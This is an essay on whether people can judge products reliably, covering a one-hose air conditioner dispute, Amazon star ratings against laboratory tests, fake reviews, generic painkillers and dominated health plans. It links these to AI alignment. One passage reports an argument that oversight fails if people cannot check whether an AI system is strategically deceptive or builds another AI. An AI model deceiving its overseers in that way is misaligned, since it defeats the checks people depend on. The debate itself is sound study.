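The episode casts some doubt on the reliability claim, because two technically able people spent hours on one household appliance, with thermometers and published ratings, and still could not settle how much cooling it wasted. Christiano drew a more hopeful lesson. He had missed the leakage problem entirely, but it took little specialist knowledge to understand once someone pointed it out, which he connected with his view that verification is easier than generation. This is a good example of an argument that is easier to check than to think of, but Christiano needed denkenberger to raise it. Shoppers on Amazon had no such help, and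 Wentworth found no review of the top-rated unit that mentioned the warm air.

### Whether informed buyers would choose differently

A test of an air conditioner can't show whether buyers miss the flaw, as Wentworth claims they do. Even if the loss of cooling is large, buyers who knew about it and preferred a cheaper or simpler machine did not make a mistake.

One commenter on Wentworth's results argued that the one-hose unit had clearly cooled well enough, since it brought the room down to about 66°F when it was about 86.5°F outside. The argument is reasonable in principle, because someone who is already comfortable gains little from further cooling. But the test gives it little support, because the room was at about 69°F in the control run with the machine off. A fair test of whether the unit cools well enough needs a room that would otherwise be unpleasantly hot.

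Another commenter had bought a one-hose unit knowing that two-hose units existed. It was cheaper, so they could afford it sooner, and they wanted only one hose to reconnect because they expected to move the unit every day. They also listed what a second hose would require, including another fan, more internal ducting and room for a second opening in the window panel. All of this adds noise, bulk or cost.

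An industry survey somewhat supports the idea that convenience matters. The most common reasons for choosing a portable unit were being able to store it in cooler weather (36% of buyers) and move it between rooms (34%), according to figures manufacturers submitted for the Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2023). The department doubted that many owners move their units on a normal day, because refitting the hoses and window bracket takes effort.

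Wentworth replied that a spare hose costs about $20 on Amazon, while the machine costs $300 to $500. He thought the second hose would be worth buying unless the improvement was well below 30%. A commenter who had worked on federal efficiency rules came to a similar view with more cautious numbers. If a second hose adds $30 (15%) to the price of a $200 machine and provides 25% more cooling, a small two-hose unit gives more cooling per dollar than a larger one-hose unit, even ignoring electricity costs.

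Sales figures cannot settle whether buyers are missing a flaw. One commenter searched a large Dutch retailer and found that only three of 694 labelled models had two hoses. They took this as a sign that the market had adapted to a country with few hot days, where almost any machine will do. But the figure would be the same if buyers had never heard of infiltration.

More relevant evidence, though only an anecdote, came from someone who bought an efficient window unit because it was quiet. They had assumed that the efficiency claims were exaggerated, then found that the unit saved them more than $15 a month. They wrote that they would have given efficiency more weight had they known. Wentworth's claim needs evidence of this kind from many buyers, ideally from an experiment in which researchers explain infiltration to only some shoppers. Without it, the example shows that buyers can overlook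 a real cost, but not how many would pay to avoid it.

### What the official rating measures

Shoppers who cannot measure infiltration themselves can rely on a government test that measures it. The Department of Energy (2016) created two ratings for portable units. Seasonally adjusted cooling capacity (SACC) is the heat a unit removes per hour, minus the heat that returns through infiltration and the hose walls. The combined energy efficiency ratio (CEER) compares cooling with electricity use.

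Both ratings combine performance at two outdoor temperatures, 95°F and 83°F, with the room at 80°F. Wentworth found that about 80% of the weight goes to the 83°F condition. Infiltration does little harm at that temperature because the outside air is only 3°F warmer than the room. With exhaust at 130°F, Christiano's formula gives a loss from infiltration of 6% at 83°F and 30% at 95°F. Weighting these 80 to 20 gives about 11%, so the loss on a 95°F afternoon would be nearly three times the weighted average.

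There is a fair case for this weighting. The Department of Energy estimates that a single-speed unit runs its compressor for 586 hours a year in the milder condition and 164 in the hotter one, so a rating meant to predict a season's electricity use should lean towards mild weather. Someone who buys a unit for one very hot week in July needs a rating that gives more weight to hot weather. Christiano agreed that the official mix favoured one-hose units too much. He guessed that the typical user cools a room by about 10°F, whereas the official mix averages 5.4°F.

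Manufacturers also had a say in the test. Wentworth found in the official record that De'Longhi, which makes air conditioners, had warned that counting infiltration would hurt one-hose units most and could drive them off the market. The department answered that the milder conditions it had since chosen would reduce the effect. The department may have had good reasons for choosing those conditions, but a company has a strong incentive to oppose a test that makes its products look bad.

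Comparing portable units with window units is even harder. Two energy organisations from the American Northwest told the department that its separate tests could make portable units look more efficient than window units, when the opposite is generally true. The department accepted that comparable ratings could help shoppers but kept the tests separate because people use the machines differently. In one survey, 47% of people with room air conditioners (mostly window units) relied on them as their main source of cooling, compared with 22% of people with portable units.

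In 2023 the Department of Energy published a new test that better reflects how single-speed machines switch on and off in mild weather. It still uses 95°F and 83°F, and manufacturers only have to use it once the department sets new efficiency standards based on it. The existing standard dates from 2020 and took effect in January 2025. NEEA's *Portable AC Standard Evaluation Report* (2025) describes it as the first to cover both one-hose and two-hose units. In May 2025 the department proposed to stop regulating portable air conditioners under the programme, and its page on them lists no final decision. The older test was still in the federal regulations in July 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes them.

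### Laboratory tests in 2025 and 2026

RTINGS, which buys products and tests them in its own laboratory, has since compared the two designs more carefully than Wentworth could in a bedroom. Its results do not clearly favour either side. In *Whynter Elite ARC-122DS Air Conditioner Review* (2025), RTINGS expected a two-hose unit to be more efficient than one-hose rivals but found little difference.

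The two-hose Whynter removed 4,933 British thermal units (BTU) of heat per hour, against an official capacity of 7,000. A one-hose Black+Decker removed 3,852, against an official 6,000, according to RTINGS's *Black+Decker BPACT12HWT vs Whynter Elite ARC-122DS*. The two-hose unit therefore removed 28% more heat, but RTINGS tested the two with different versions of its test. The older version counted the heat removed by condensing moisture, and the newer one appears to leave it out. Without that heat, the lead shrinks to about 18%, close to the 17% difference in official capacity. RTINGS called the pair "pretty evenly matched".

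RTINGS does not report the temperature of the air that replaced the one-hose unit's exhaust. The dispute depends on that temperature, because replacement air from a cool laboratory would hide most of the flaw.

The type of compressor matters too. A fixed-speed compressor switches on and off to hold a temperature, while an inverter compressor can slow down and keep running. *Test Bench 1.0 Changelog* (Jakab, 2025) reported that RTINGS had found inverter models far better suited to a wide range of room sizes. A fixed-speed, two-hose Hisense removed 5,900 BTU per hour when RTINGS retested it in September 2026, against an official figure of 10,000. RTINGS's *Hisense AP1022HW1GD Air Conditioner Review* (2025) rates an LG inverter model as more energy-efficient, although it has only one hose.

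A shopper who had learned from the 2022 debate to prefer two hoses to one could therefore have picked the less efficient machine. The best portable units on sale in 2026 have both an inverter and two hoses, so the second hose probably still helps when the machines are otherwise equally good.

Ordinary buying guides now explain the flaw. In Today's *I Tested Portable AC Units on the Hottest Days of the Year*, a contractor warns that one-hose units can pull warm air back in and recommends checking the SACC figure, although that figure gives more weight to performance in mild weather. Buyers no longer need to work out the physics, but they need to read the guide before they buy.

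### Are most household goods like this?

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He wrote that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find it was bad in ways he had not noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. He thought this was normal for most goods and that Christiano saw it as rare at most. Christiano did not reply there, and one commenter who disagreed with Wentworth said this was a poor description of Christiano's views.

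Wentworth offered little evidence about how common such goods are. After the 2022 test, he argued that hidden flaws could not be very rare, because otherwise nobody would have found one. But he went looking for an example, and someone who searches long enough can find one even if such flaws are uncommon. When a commenter asked for more cases, he answered that the claim was testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work because it required deep research into many different products. Another commenter had the opposite impression and said that learning more about popular goods mostly revealed clever features they had missed.

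Someone also asked whether Wentworth still believed that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers are easier to check than to find. He did, but he replied that most real problems are not in NP, and gave the example of buying a fridge. Suppose he wants the fridge that is best by his own long-term values. To put this problem in NP, he would have to write down a test that only the best fridge would pass. He said he could not do this even with a perfect simulation of himself to consult, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses quite matches his long-term values. If an AI system gave him a proof that one fridge was best, he could not tell whether the proof relied on the right assumptions about those values.

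A commenter objected that the fridge example has nothing to do with computational difficulty. Nobody has stated the problem precisely, and if someone wrote a formula that scored each fridge, a computer could score them all and pick the winner. This is correct, but it hardly weakens Wentworth's point, because shoppers don't have the formula. A better objection is that he set a very high standard. Most people only need a fridge that keeps food cold, isn't too noisy and lasts for years. A laboratory can test much of that, even if no test can find the ideal fridge for one person's whole life.

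Several commenters defended the everyday version of the claim. One wrote that finding out whether a chair is comfortable is much easier than making one, because anyone can sit in it. Wentworth answered that his neck had often become sore at a desk because the chair and screen put it at an awkward angle, and that finding the cause took some investigation. So a chair's comfort is harder to judge over a full day than in the first minute, even for the person sitting in it.

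Another reply was that buyers have limited time. With enough research, someone could probably improve almost any product, but a shopper has a tiny fraction of the time that would take and only wants to end up better off. By that standard, a hidden flaw matters only if finding it would have been worth the effort. Shoppers may be right not to spend a weekend reading about air conditioners, but that doesn't make their judgment more accurate.

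A third commenter said that Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim, because verification can be easier than generation without being easy. To refute "verification is easier than generation", he would have to show that making a better fridge from scratch takes less work than noticing the flaws in an existing one, and he had not tried to. This reply fully defends the claim that evaluating takes less work than generating, but it gives up the claim that evaluating is reliable.

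Wentworth answered that delegation needs reliable checks on every property that matters. If people's survival depends on being sure of even one property of an AI system that they cannot check, it is not safe to hand over the work of aligning that system, even if they can check all the others. His examples of such properties included whether the system is strategically deceptive and whether it builds another AI system. A commenter replied that deception takes many forms, and that developers could learn from catching the simpler ones and change how they train the system. That would help if the simple forms resemble the dangerous ones, which is hard to know in advance.

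Hidden flaws in consumer goods rarely have stakes this high. A one-hose air conditioner wastes electricity and cools a room less well than it could, but its owner can replace it next summer. Another commenter wrote that air conditioners had "very little bearing on alignment" and said that Christiano thought the same. That seems right if the question is whether people can supervise AI research, because the flaw was never hard for experts to find. Engineers understood it, and the government had a test for it years before Wentworth complained. Buyers missed it because they relied on what they could feel and on other buyers' star ratings.

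## Star ratings compared with laboratory tests

The 4.7-star air conditioner was a single product, and Wentworth chose it because it suited his argument. *Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) had already compared the average Amazon ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with their scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that buys products and tests them in laboratories.

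Bart de Langhe became interested in the question after shopping for a car seat for his newborn son, according to TED's *Use online reviews to decide what to buy?* (2019). He could pay $300 for a well-known brand or $50 for an unknown one. He read the reviews of the $300 seat, found them mostly positive and bought it. He later discovered that Consumer Reports had scored it well below the $50 seat for crash protection and ease of use.

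Crash protection is a credence quality for nearly every parent. People who review a car seat can describe the buckle and the fabric, but hardly any have been in a crash with it. The same is largely true of bike helmets and smoke alarms, which the study also covered.

### How often ratings and tests agreed

The higher-rated of two products did better in the tests only 57% of the time, de Langhe said in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study*. Chance would give 50%. Even when two products were more than one star apart, the higher-rated one did better only about 65% of the time, according to The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews*. In about a third of the categories, products with better test scores tended to have lower ratings, according to an Ars Technica article that Low (2016) reposted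 as *User Ratings Are Unreliable*.

The laboratory tests might have been wrong, so the researchers also collected second-hand prices from two sources, reasoning that a product that works well and lasts should hold its value. Ratings did not predict resale prices either. This check is limited, because second-hand buyers may be unable to tell good products from bad ones (Akerlof's lemons problem), and a good product may then not fetch a higher price.

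In two experiments, shoppers still relied heavily on the average star rating and gave less weight to the price and the number of ratings. In one, they looked up pairs of products on Amazon and judged which one Consumer Reports would score higher. In the other, they judged which product was better.

Ignoring the number of ratings can be a serious mistake. Suppose individual ratings of a product typically vary by about 1.2 stars. The average of five ratings has a typical error of about 0.54 stars, more than the difference between a 4.2 and a 4.6. With 500 ratings, the error shrinks to about 0.05 stars. Average ratings matched the tests somewhat better for products with many ratings, but the match was still poor.

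### Why honest ratings can mislead

Few buyers leave a rating. At one large retailer, 1.5% did, according to The Conversation. People who write reviews are often either delighted or angry.

Price also affects ratings, but researchers disagree about the direction. De Langhe and colleagues found that among products with equal test scores, expensive ones and premium brands got more stars. Brand image explained more of the variation in ratings than tested quality did. Ying Zeng and colleagues, however, found in six studies of everyday items such as power banks and projectors that people judged expensive products more harshly because they expected more for their money (University of Colorado Boulder, *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why*, 2025).

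Both results could be right. Expensive products may look or feel better in ways that Consumer Reports does not score, and on Amazon this may raise their ratings more than their buyers' higher standards lower them.

The two groups also disagree about how shoppers interpret the stars. An earlier version of *Navigating by the Stars* reported that shoppers take ratings to mean value for money, or quality minus price. In Zeng's studies, readers assumed that raters had judged quality alone. A shopper comparing a cheap product rated 4.6 with an expensive one rated 4.2 can't easily tell how much of the difference comes from the price.

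High expectations can even give the better product the lower rating. *User-Generated Star Ratings Are Not Inherently Comparable* (Meister and Reinholtz, 2022) showed this with two versions of a paid online task, counting the zeros in a grid. In both versions, workers had a 90% chance of earning 5 cents for each correct answer. The rest of the time, they earned 25 cents in the better version and 4 cents in the worse one. The better version could never pay less than the worse one, and its average payment was 7 cents, compared with 4.9.

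Most workers in both groups earned 5 cents, which disappointed those who had hoped for 25 and pleased those who had risked getting 4. The better task averaged 3.73 stars, while the worse one averaged 4.44.

The researchers then let new workers choose a task. Only 4.3% picked the worse task when they saw just how much each one paid, compared with 92.3% when they saw just the stars. When they saw both, 15.1% picked the worse task, even though the pay information alone was enough to choose correctly. Meister and Reinholtz designed the tasks to create disappointment, so reversals this large are probably rare in shops. But every rating came from someone who had done the task and had no reason to lie.

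Experienced buyers may create a similar problem. Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025) explain in *How Top Reviewers Skew Online Ratings* that these buyers tend to choose better products and rate them more strictly, so a better product can end up with a lower average.

Earlier votes influence later ones too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings* describes an experiment in which researchers added a single positive vote to some comments on a website. Those comments were 30% more likely than the others to reach a score of 10 or more, when the site's average was 1.9. Seeing the current average makes a crowd's rating less reliable because its members no longer judge independently.

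### Whether laboratory scores measure what buyers want

The 2016 study drew three critical commentaries from other marketing researchers. In *Imperfect Progress*, Simonson argued that reviews often greatly improve people's estimates of quality, that only a small minority of consumers use Consumer Reports, and that the study's conclusions were too strong. He also questioned whether objective performance matters. Winer and Fader called the results neither insightful nor important, and Kozinets thought they covered only a small part of what people experience as consumers.

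De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) replied in *Star wars* that performance does matter and that Winer and Fader had misunderstood the study's purpose. The three agreed with Kozinets.

Simonson's doubt is reasonable for a product like headphones. A laboratory may mark a pair down for inaccurate sound even though its owners love the heavy bass or the looks. Testers also decide how much each quality counts towards the total, and a buyer with other priorities could reasonably rank the products differently. Reviews contain information that a test of one or two units misses. If eight of 300 owners report a snapped hinge, a reader learns something about how often it breaks.

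His doubt is much less convincing for smoke alarms, because no one prefers an alarm that misses smoke. De Langhe and colleagues chose categories in which people broadly agree about what makes a product better. They also found that shoppers relied on star ratings when predicting laboratory scores, so these shoppers were mistaken about what the ratings measure, whatever their own preferences.

In *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, Köcher and Köcher (2018) replicated the earlier finding that ratings match tests only weakly.

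Star ratings could still fairly measure how pleased owners are. That would give some support to Leike's phone example as far as preferences go, but it would not help a parent who wants to know which car seat protects a child.

### What 57% agreement is worth to a shopper

A simple model shows how much shoppers gain from ratings this accurate. Suppose that tested quality and average rating both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and have a correlation of *ρ* (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). For two products picked at random, the chance that the higher-rated one is also the better one is

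1/2 + arcsin(*ρ*)/π

Setting this equal to 0.57 gives arcsin(*ρ*) = 0.07π, so *ρ* is about 0.22. Squaring this correlation shows that ratings account for only about 5% of the variation in quality.

Suppose the shopper chooses from ten products, and we measure quality in standard deviations, where about two thirds of products lie within one standard deviation of the mean. The best of ten random products is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect judge gains 1.54 over someone who picks at random. The top-rated product's rating is also 1.54 above the mean on average, but its quality is on average only 22% as far above the mean. The shopper who buys it gains about 0.34 (0.22 × 1.54).

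| How often the higher-rated of two products is better | Correlation | Gain from buying the top-rated of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 57% | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.54 |

A gain of 0.34 takes the shopper from an average product to one that beats about 63% of products, while the perfect judge's choice beats about 94%. Sorting by rating is not very reliable, but it takes only a few seconds, so the small gain may well be worth having.

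The model leaves out price and assumes that all ratings are equally dependable and that the correlation is the same in every category. It also treats the laboratory score as the true quality. If the tests contain random errors, the correlation between ratings and real quality is probably a little higher than 0.22.

The negative correlations in a third of categories are weak evidence that ratings are actively misleading for some kinds of product. The study had only about 11 products per category, and under the model, a true correlation of 0.22 would come out negative by chance more than a quarter of the time in samples that small.

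### When sellers pay for stars

The calculation also assumes that no seller tries to inflate its rating. Suppose one of the ten sellers buys enough five-star reviews to come top, and that sellers of good and bad products are equally likely to do this. The top-rated product is then no better on average than a random pick, so the gain of 0.34 falls to zero.

One cheat hardly makes the ratings as a whole less accurate. Ten products make 45 pairs, and the ratings still agree with the tests 57% of the time in the 36 pairs that don't include the cheat's product. In the other nine they agree half the time, so overall agreement only drops to about 56%. A researcher who measured average accuracy could easily miss the change, even though it makes the top rating worthless. If cheats tend to sell worse products, buying the top-rated one is worse than picking at random.

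*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked Amazon sellers who recruited paid reviewers in large private groups on Facebook and other sites. Sellers bought reviews for many kinds of product, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. Ratings rose significantly after the purchases, but only for a short time. A sharp, temporary change in Amazon's policy let the researchers isolate the effect of the manipulation on sales, and they found that it was large.

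Which?'s *The real impact of fake reviews* describes a 2020 experiment with 9,988 people that measured how easily fake reviews mislead shoppers. On a copy of Amazon's website, each person chose one of five real products at the same price, with a chance of winning the one they picked. Which? had tested some of the products in its laboratories and labelled one "Don't Buy", but participants could not see the label. Only that product received fake reviews.

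| What shoppers saw for the worst product | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Its genuine reviews | 10.5% |
| Inflated star rating | 16.3% |
| Inflated rating and fake review text | 23.1% |
| Inflated rating and obviously suspicious text | 21.6% |
| Inflated rating, fake text and a platform endorsement | 24.8% |
| All of these, with a warning about fake reviews | 19.0% |

If people had chosen at random, 20% would have picked the worst product, so those who saw genuine reviews avoided it fairly well. This supports the reliability claim, although they could also see brands and specifications. Fake reviews removed their advantage over random choice, but some of this effect came from position, because Which? also moved the product with inflated ratings to the top of the list.

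The suspicious text included two reviews of face cream and admissions that the seller had offered rewards, but it worked nearly as well as the more careful version. Frequent Amazon users were more likely than others to choose the worst product when it had fake reviews. People who spent longer on the task were also more likely to choose it when it had fake text as well as fake stars.

Which? also bought and tested eight highly rated products whose Amazon pages showed signs of fake reviews. Lester reports in *Amazon tech with fake reviews rated 'Don't Buy' in Which? labs* that three scored below 40%, including headphones with 4.9 stars. A vacuum cleaner came with a scratchcard that offered £5 for a review. Another pair of headphones went from 1,160 reviews to 45 within about two weeks, apparently because Amazon had removed the rest, and its rating dropped to 3.6. Which? chose these products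 because they looked suspicious, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

Estimates of the share of reviews that are fake range from 8.5% to 40%, according to Consumer Reports (2023), while Amazon told Which? that over 99% of the reviews its customers had read in the previous month were authentic. Evaluating whether a review is honest is evidently hard in itself.

The Consumer Reports figures come from a comment on a rule proposed by the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission adopted the rule in August 2024 and can now seek fines from companies that knowingly buy or sell fake reviews. Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025. These laws make cheating riskier, but regulators still have to find the fake reviews.

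### How slowly reputations follow quality

Bad judgments would matter less if buyers soon corrected them. *How Does Objective Quality Affect Perceived Quality?* (Mitra and Golder, 2006) measured how long this takes, using data on 241 products in 46 categories over 12 years. It took objective quality from Consumer Reports scores and perceived quality from an annual survey in which more than 30,000 Americans rated products from 0 to 10. Respondents could rate products they had never used.

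When a product's tested quality changed, only about 20% of the eventual effect on its reputation appeared in the first year. Mitra and Golder wrote in a later summary of their work that about 35% had appeared by the end of the second year. The full effect took about six years. A new phone's reputation therefore partly reflects the quality of earlier models.

Reputations fell faster after a decline in quality than they rose after an improvement, which gives buyers some protection. But compared with other brands, those that already had a good name were rewarded three years sooner for improving and punished a year later for getting worse. A trusted brand name is therefore a weaker safeguard than Akerlof suggested.

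Mitra and Golder concluded that customers do learn, so firms have a reason to improve their products even though the reward comes late. In their data, price had a correlation of 0.16 with tested quality, not far below the 0.22 that 57% agreement implies for star ratings. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different products and decades, but they suggest that a star rating may not be much better than price as a guide to test results.

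### When ratings help

*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) found conditions in which ratings work well. Its experiment replaced products with two quizzes about celebrities and fictional characters. Participants could either pay £1.70 to take a quiz and earn £0.45 for each right answer, or keep their money and do a free counting task. The quizzes had neutral names, so participants knew little about them unless they saw ratings. Participants entered one at a time in groups of 30, and each could see the average rating that earlier participants had given each quiz.

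In one version, everyone had reason to prefer the same quiz because it was easier. People in a pretest earned £3.90 on it and £2.40 on the other. Ratings raised the earnings of the last 15 people in each group by about £0.43, mainly because many more of them chose the easier quiz.

In another version, one quiz suited people over 50 and the other suited people under 30. Ratings shifted money towards the age group whose quiz was rated higher, without changing average earnings. Which quiz was rated higher depended partly on who happened to arrive first. Showing people only the ratings from their own age group helped, but holding ratings back until a quiz had five did not.

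This supports part of Simonson's case, because ratings can carry useful information about quality. But the conditions were unusually good, since participants learned exactly how much they had earned before they rated the quiz, 97% of those who took one rated it, and nobody was selling anything. Parents who rate a car seat never get that kind of feedback about crash protection. Bohren and colleagues also warn that their gains come from a setting where people had little other information, so ratings would probably add less in a shop where other information is plentiful.

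### AI assistants as a new kind of reviewer

Shoppers can now also rely on AI's judgment. Zeng recommends AI summaries of reviews because they can pick out the main complaints and strengths from hundreds of comments. The summaries save a great deal of reading, and review text contains far more information than the average rating.

However, the accuracy of a summary depends on the reviews behind it. If few owners can detect a fault, or the seller has paid for most of the comments, the summary will probably be wrong too, even if it is clearer than the reviews. An AI system might notice that two reviews of a pair of headphones describe face cream, but sellers would then have a reason to write fakes it doesn't detect, which may be easier than making better headphones.

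An assistant could avoid some of these problems by learning from results instead of opinions. Bohren and colleagues tested a simple version of this, using a statistical formula rather than a chatbot. The formula was based on earlier participants' results. It predicted what each person would earn on each quiz from their age, gender, confidence and attitude to risk, and recommended the quiz with the higher predicted earnings. In the market with two age groups, people who received these recommendations earned significantly more than people with no guidance, and about as much as people who saw ratings from their own age group.

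The formula also had a weakness, because its data came only from people who chose to take a quiz, and they may have been better at quizzes than people who didn't. The formula led more people to buy, but those who used it to choose the right quiz earned less than those who chose the right quiz using their own age group's ratings.

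## Painkillers and health plans: choices with a known right answer

When buyers disagree with a laboratory, as Amazon's raters did with Consumer Reports, they may have wanted something the laboratory did not measure. That explanation is much weaker when two products differ in little except price. A supermarket's own ibuprofen, for example, contains the same drug as the American brand Advil. Similarly, some employers offer two health plans that cover the same care, but one leaves the employee with less money however healthy or ill they turn out to be. Economists call an option "dominated" if another option is at least as good in every outcome and better in some. Someone who picks a dominated option has almost certainly made a mistake, and researchers can tell without knowing much about that person's tastes.

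Painkillers are a slightly less clean test than insurance, because pills with the same active ingredient can differ in coating and taste. Shoppers also have to trust that the pills are equivalent. Carrera and Villas-Boas (2023) explain in *Generic Aversion and Observational Learning in the Over-the-Counter Drug Market* that makers of newer generic drugs need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For older drugs such as acetaminophen (Tylenol, or paracetamol in Britain), the FDA sets rules for production and labelling but does not examine each maker's pills. Clinical studies have found no difference in safety or effectiveness between brands and generics.

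### Who pays for the brand

In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) studied painkiller purchases to find out whether people who know more about a product pay extra for the national brand. If experts rarely do, other shoppers probably pay extra because they don't know what the experts know.

Their purchase data came from Homescan, a panel of American households run by the market research company Nielsen. The data covered more than 77 million shopping trips by 125,114 households between 2004 and 2011, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Informed Shoppers and Brand Premiums* (2014). The economists used each main shopper's occupation, education and college subject as indirect signs of knowledge. They also asked some of the households what the active ingredients were in Advil, Aleve, Bayer, Excedrin and Tylenol, as the trade publication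 Pink Sheet (2013) reported from an early draft.

Pharmacists chose a national brand of headache remedy 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average consumer. Pharmacists and physicians together bought the store brand 91% of the time, 15 percentage points more often than otherwise similar shoppers. Compared with similar people, shoppers in other healthcare jobs were 8 points more likely to buy the store brand, and shoppers with a college degree were 4 points more likely. Pharmacists and doctors bought the cheaper pills even though their high incomes might be expected to push them towards the national brand.

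The survey showed a similar pattern. Shoppers who correctly named all the active ingredients had an 85% chance of buying the store brand, 19 points higher than those who named none. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one based on occupation, because shoppers may have learned the ingredients by buying the store brand. A box of store-brand ibuprofen has "ibuprofen" on the front in large letters.

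The average consumer in these data did quite well, choosing the store brand about three times out of four. Pharmacists bought the national brand 9% of the time, and if that is the right benchmark, expertise eliminates about two thirds of national-brand purchases. Some of the remaining 9% may not be mistakes, since a pharmacist may prefer a particular coating or find the brand on sale.

To choose well, pharmacists needed to know only that two boxes contain the same drug and that the difference in name does not matter, not how to make the pills. Both boxes show that the drug is the same, because the FDA requires a standard label listing the active ingredients. These purchases support the claim that evaluating takes less effort than generating even more strongly than phone purchases do, because the necessary knowledge can be stated in one sentence.

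Chefs provided a second test, with pantry staples such as salt, sugar and baking powder. Nearly 80% of their purchases were store brands, compared with 60% for the average consumer. Much of that gap reflects other differences between chefs and other shoppers. The national-brand share of chefs' purchases was 12 points lower than that of demographically similar people, so expertise reduced national-brand purchases by somewhat more than a third.

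### What full information would change

Bronnenberg and colleagues extended the analysis to 50 health product categories and 241 food and drink categories. They concluded that misinformation and related mistakes explain a sizeable share of the extra people pay for branded health products, but a much smaller share for most food and drink. In a 2013 draft, they estimated that spending on headache remedies would fall by 13% if all consumers knew as much as pharmacists.

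NBER gives a larger figure that is easy to confuse with this one. Americans spend $196 billion a year on products that have a store-brand alternative, and they would save about $44 billion, or 22%, by always buying the store brand. But the $44 billion includes spending by people who know the alternatives and prefer the national brand, so the cost of mistakes must be smaller. How much smaller depends on the product, because taste can explain a preference for a brand of ketchup far more easily than a preference for a brand of aspirin.

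### Reassurance and placebo effects

A defender of branded painkillers could say that the extra money buys a real benefit. Pain depends partly on expectation, so people who trust a brand might get more relief from it. Even without that effect, two dollars may be a fair price for not having to worry about what is in the pill.

Carrera and Villas-Boas surveyed 298 supermarket customers, and some of the answers fit this defence. When imagining a terrible headache, 59% chose the generic painkiller at its normal price, compared with 70% when imagining restocking the medicine cupboard. Reassurance may be worth more to someone in pain, or someone in pain may just care less about saving $2, so the difference doesn't show that the brand comforts anyone.

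Other answers suggest that much of the reassurance comes from never having tried the generic. Among people who had never bought it, 47% of those asked thought the brand worked better and 25% thought it was safer. Among those who had tried the generic, only about 12% thought one version worked better than the other. Trying the generic may have changed some minds, but people who already doubted that the brand was better were probably more willing to try the generic.

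The pharmacists' purchases also limit how much reassurance can explain. If the comfort disappears once a person knows what is in the box, it depends on a mistaken belief about the pill. Such comfort can still be pleasant and even medically useful, so the shopper has not necessarily wasted the money. But it is not evidence that the shopper judged the pill accurately, which the reliability claim requires. The placebo defence hardly applies to salt and sugar.

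### Telling shoppers that the pills are equivalent

If ignorance were the whole problem, a shelf label should largely fix it. Carrera and Villas-Boas tested this for four weeks in 2012 at six northern Californian stores of a national supermarket chain. They put labels under the price tags of generic drugs in randomly chosen classes of medicine and compared sales with those in six similar stores. Before the experiment, generics made up about 45% of the packages sold. This is well below their 74% share of headache remedies in the national panel, though the 45% also covers allergy and stomach medicines.

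One set of labels said the generic was equivalent to the brand. The strongest version, taken from the FDA's approval letters, called the generic "therapeutically equivalent and bioequivalent" to the named brand, while the weakest said only that it had the same active ingredient. A second set gave the price difference as a percentage, and a third gave the share of the store's customers who chose the generic or the brand.

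| Label | Change in generics' share of purchases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the brand | +1 point | 4 points |
| Price difference | +5 points | 3 points |
| What other customers buy | +6 points | 2 points |

Only the third effect was statistically significant. Carrera and Villas-Boas calculated that it was more than two thirds as large as the effect of putting the generic on sale. It was especially strong among brand-loyal customers.

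Shoppers therefore seem to have responded more to what other local shoppers bought than to the FDA's finding. This is odd if they were evaluating the pill, because the finding is much better evidence of its quality than its popularity is. It makes more sense if they distrusted or did not understand words such as "bioequivalent" and took popularity as a sign that nothing was wrong with the product.

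However, the equivalence labels appeared in only one store, and the standard error means their true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 9. The researchers could not statistically rule out that all three kinds of label worked equally well. The safest reading is that telling shoppers the key fact as they chose had a much smaller effect than the gap between pharmacists and everyone else.

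Ignorance of prices does not explain the purchases either. In the customer survey, people underestimated the $2.20 saving on a small box of ibuprofen by 35 cents and overestimated the $3.00 saving on a large box of acetaminophen by $1.36. Those who had bought the brand most recently guessed no differently from the rest.

### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

American employers often let staff choose between health plans that differ mainly in the premium, which everyone pays, and the deductible, the amount patients pay towards their own care before the insurance starts to contribute. A plan with a lower deductible normally has a higher premium and suits people who expect large medical bills. But if the extra premium is more than the lower deductible could ever save, that plan costs more overall, however large the bills are.

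Suppose an employer offers two plans with the same doctors and treatments. One has a $500 deductible and a yearly premium of $2,000, and the other has a $1,000 deductible and a yearly premium of $1,200. After the deductible, both plans pay 80% of each bill until the patient has paid $3,000 in total for care that year. Beyond that, the plan pays everything.

| Medical bills in the year | Total cost with $500 deductible | Total cost with $1,000 deductible | Extra cost of the lower deductible |
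|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2,000 | $1,200 | $800 |
| $1,000 | $2,600 | $2,200 | $400 |
| $5,000 | $3,400 | $3,000 | $400 |
| $50,000 | $5,000 | $4,200 | $800 |

With $5,000 of bills, for example, someone on the first plan pays the $500 deductible and 20% of the other $4,500, which is $900. The premium brings the total to $3,400. On the second plan, the same person pays the $1,000 deductible, 20% of the other $4,000, and the smaller premium, for a total of $3,000.

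The plan with the lower deductible costs $800 more in premiums and can never save more than $400 on medical bills, because the patient still pays 20% of the $500 difference between the deductibles. Premiums often come out of pre-tax pay, but even at a tax rate of 30% the extra premium costs $560. Nobody needs to predict their health to choose between these plans. Fear of large bills is no reason to prefer the lower deductible, because that plan costs more even in the worst year.

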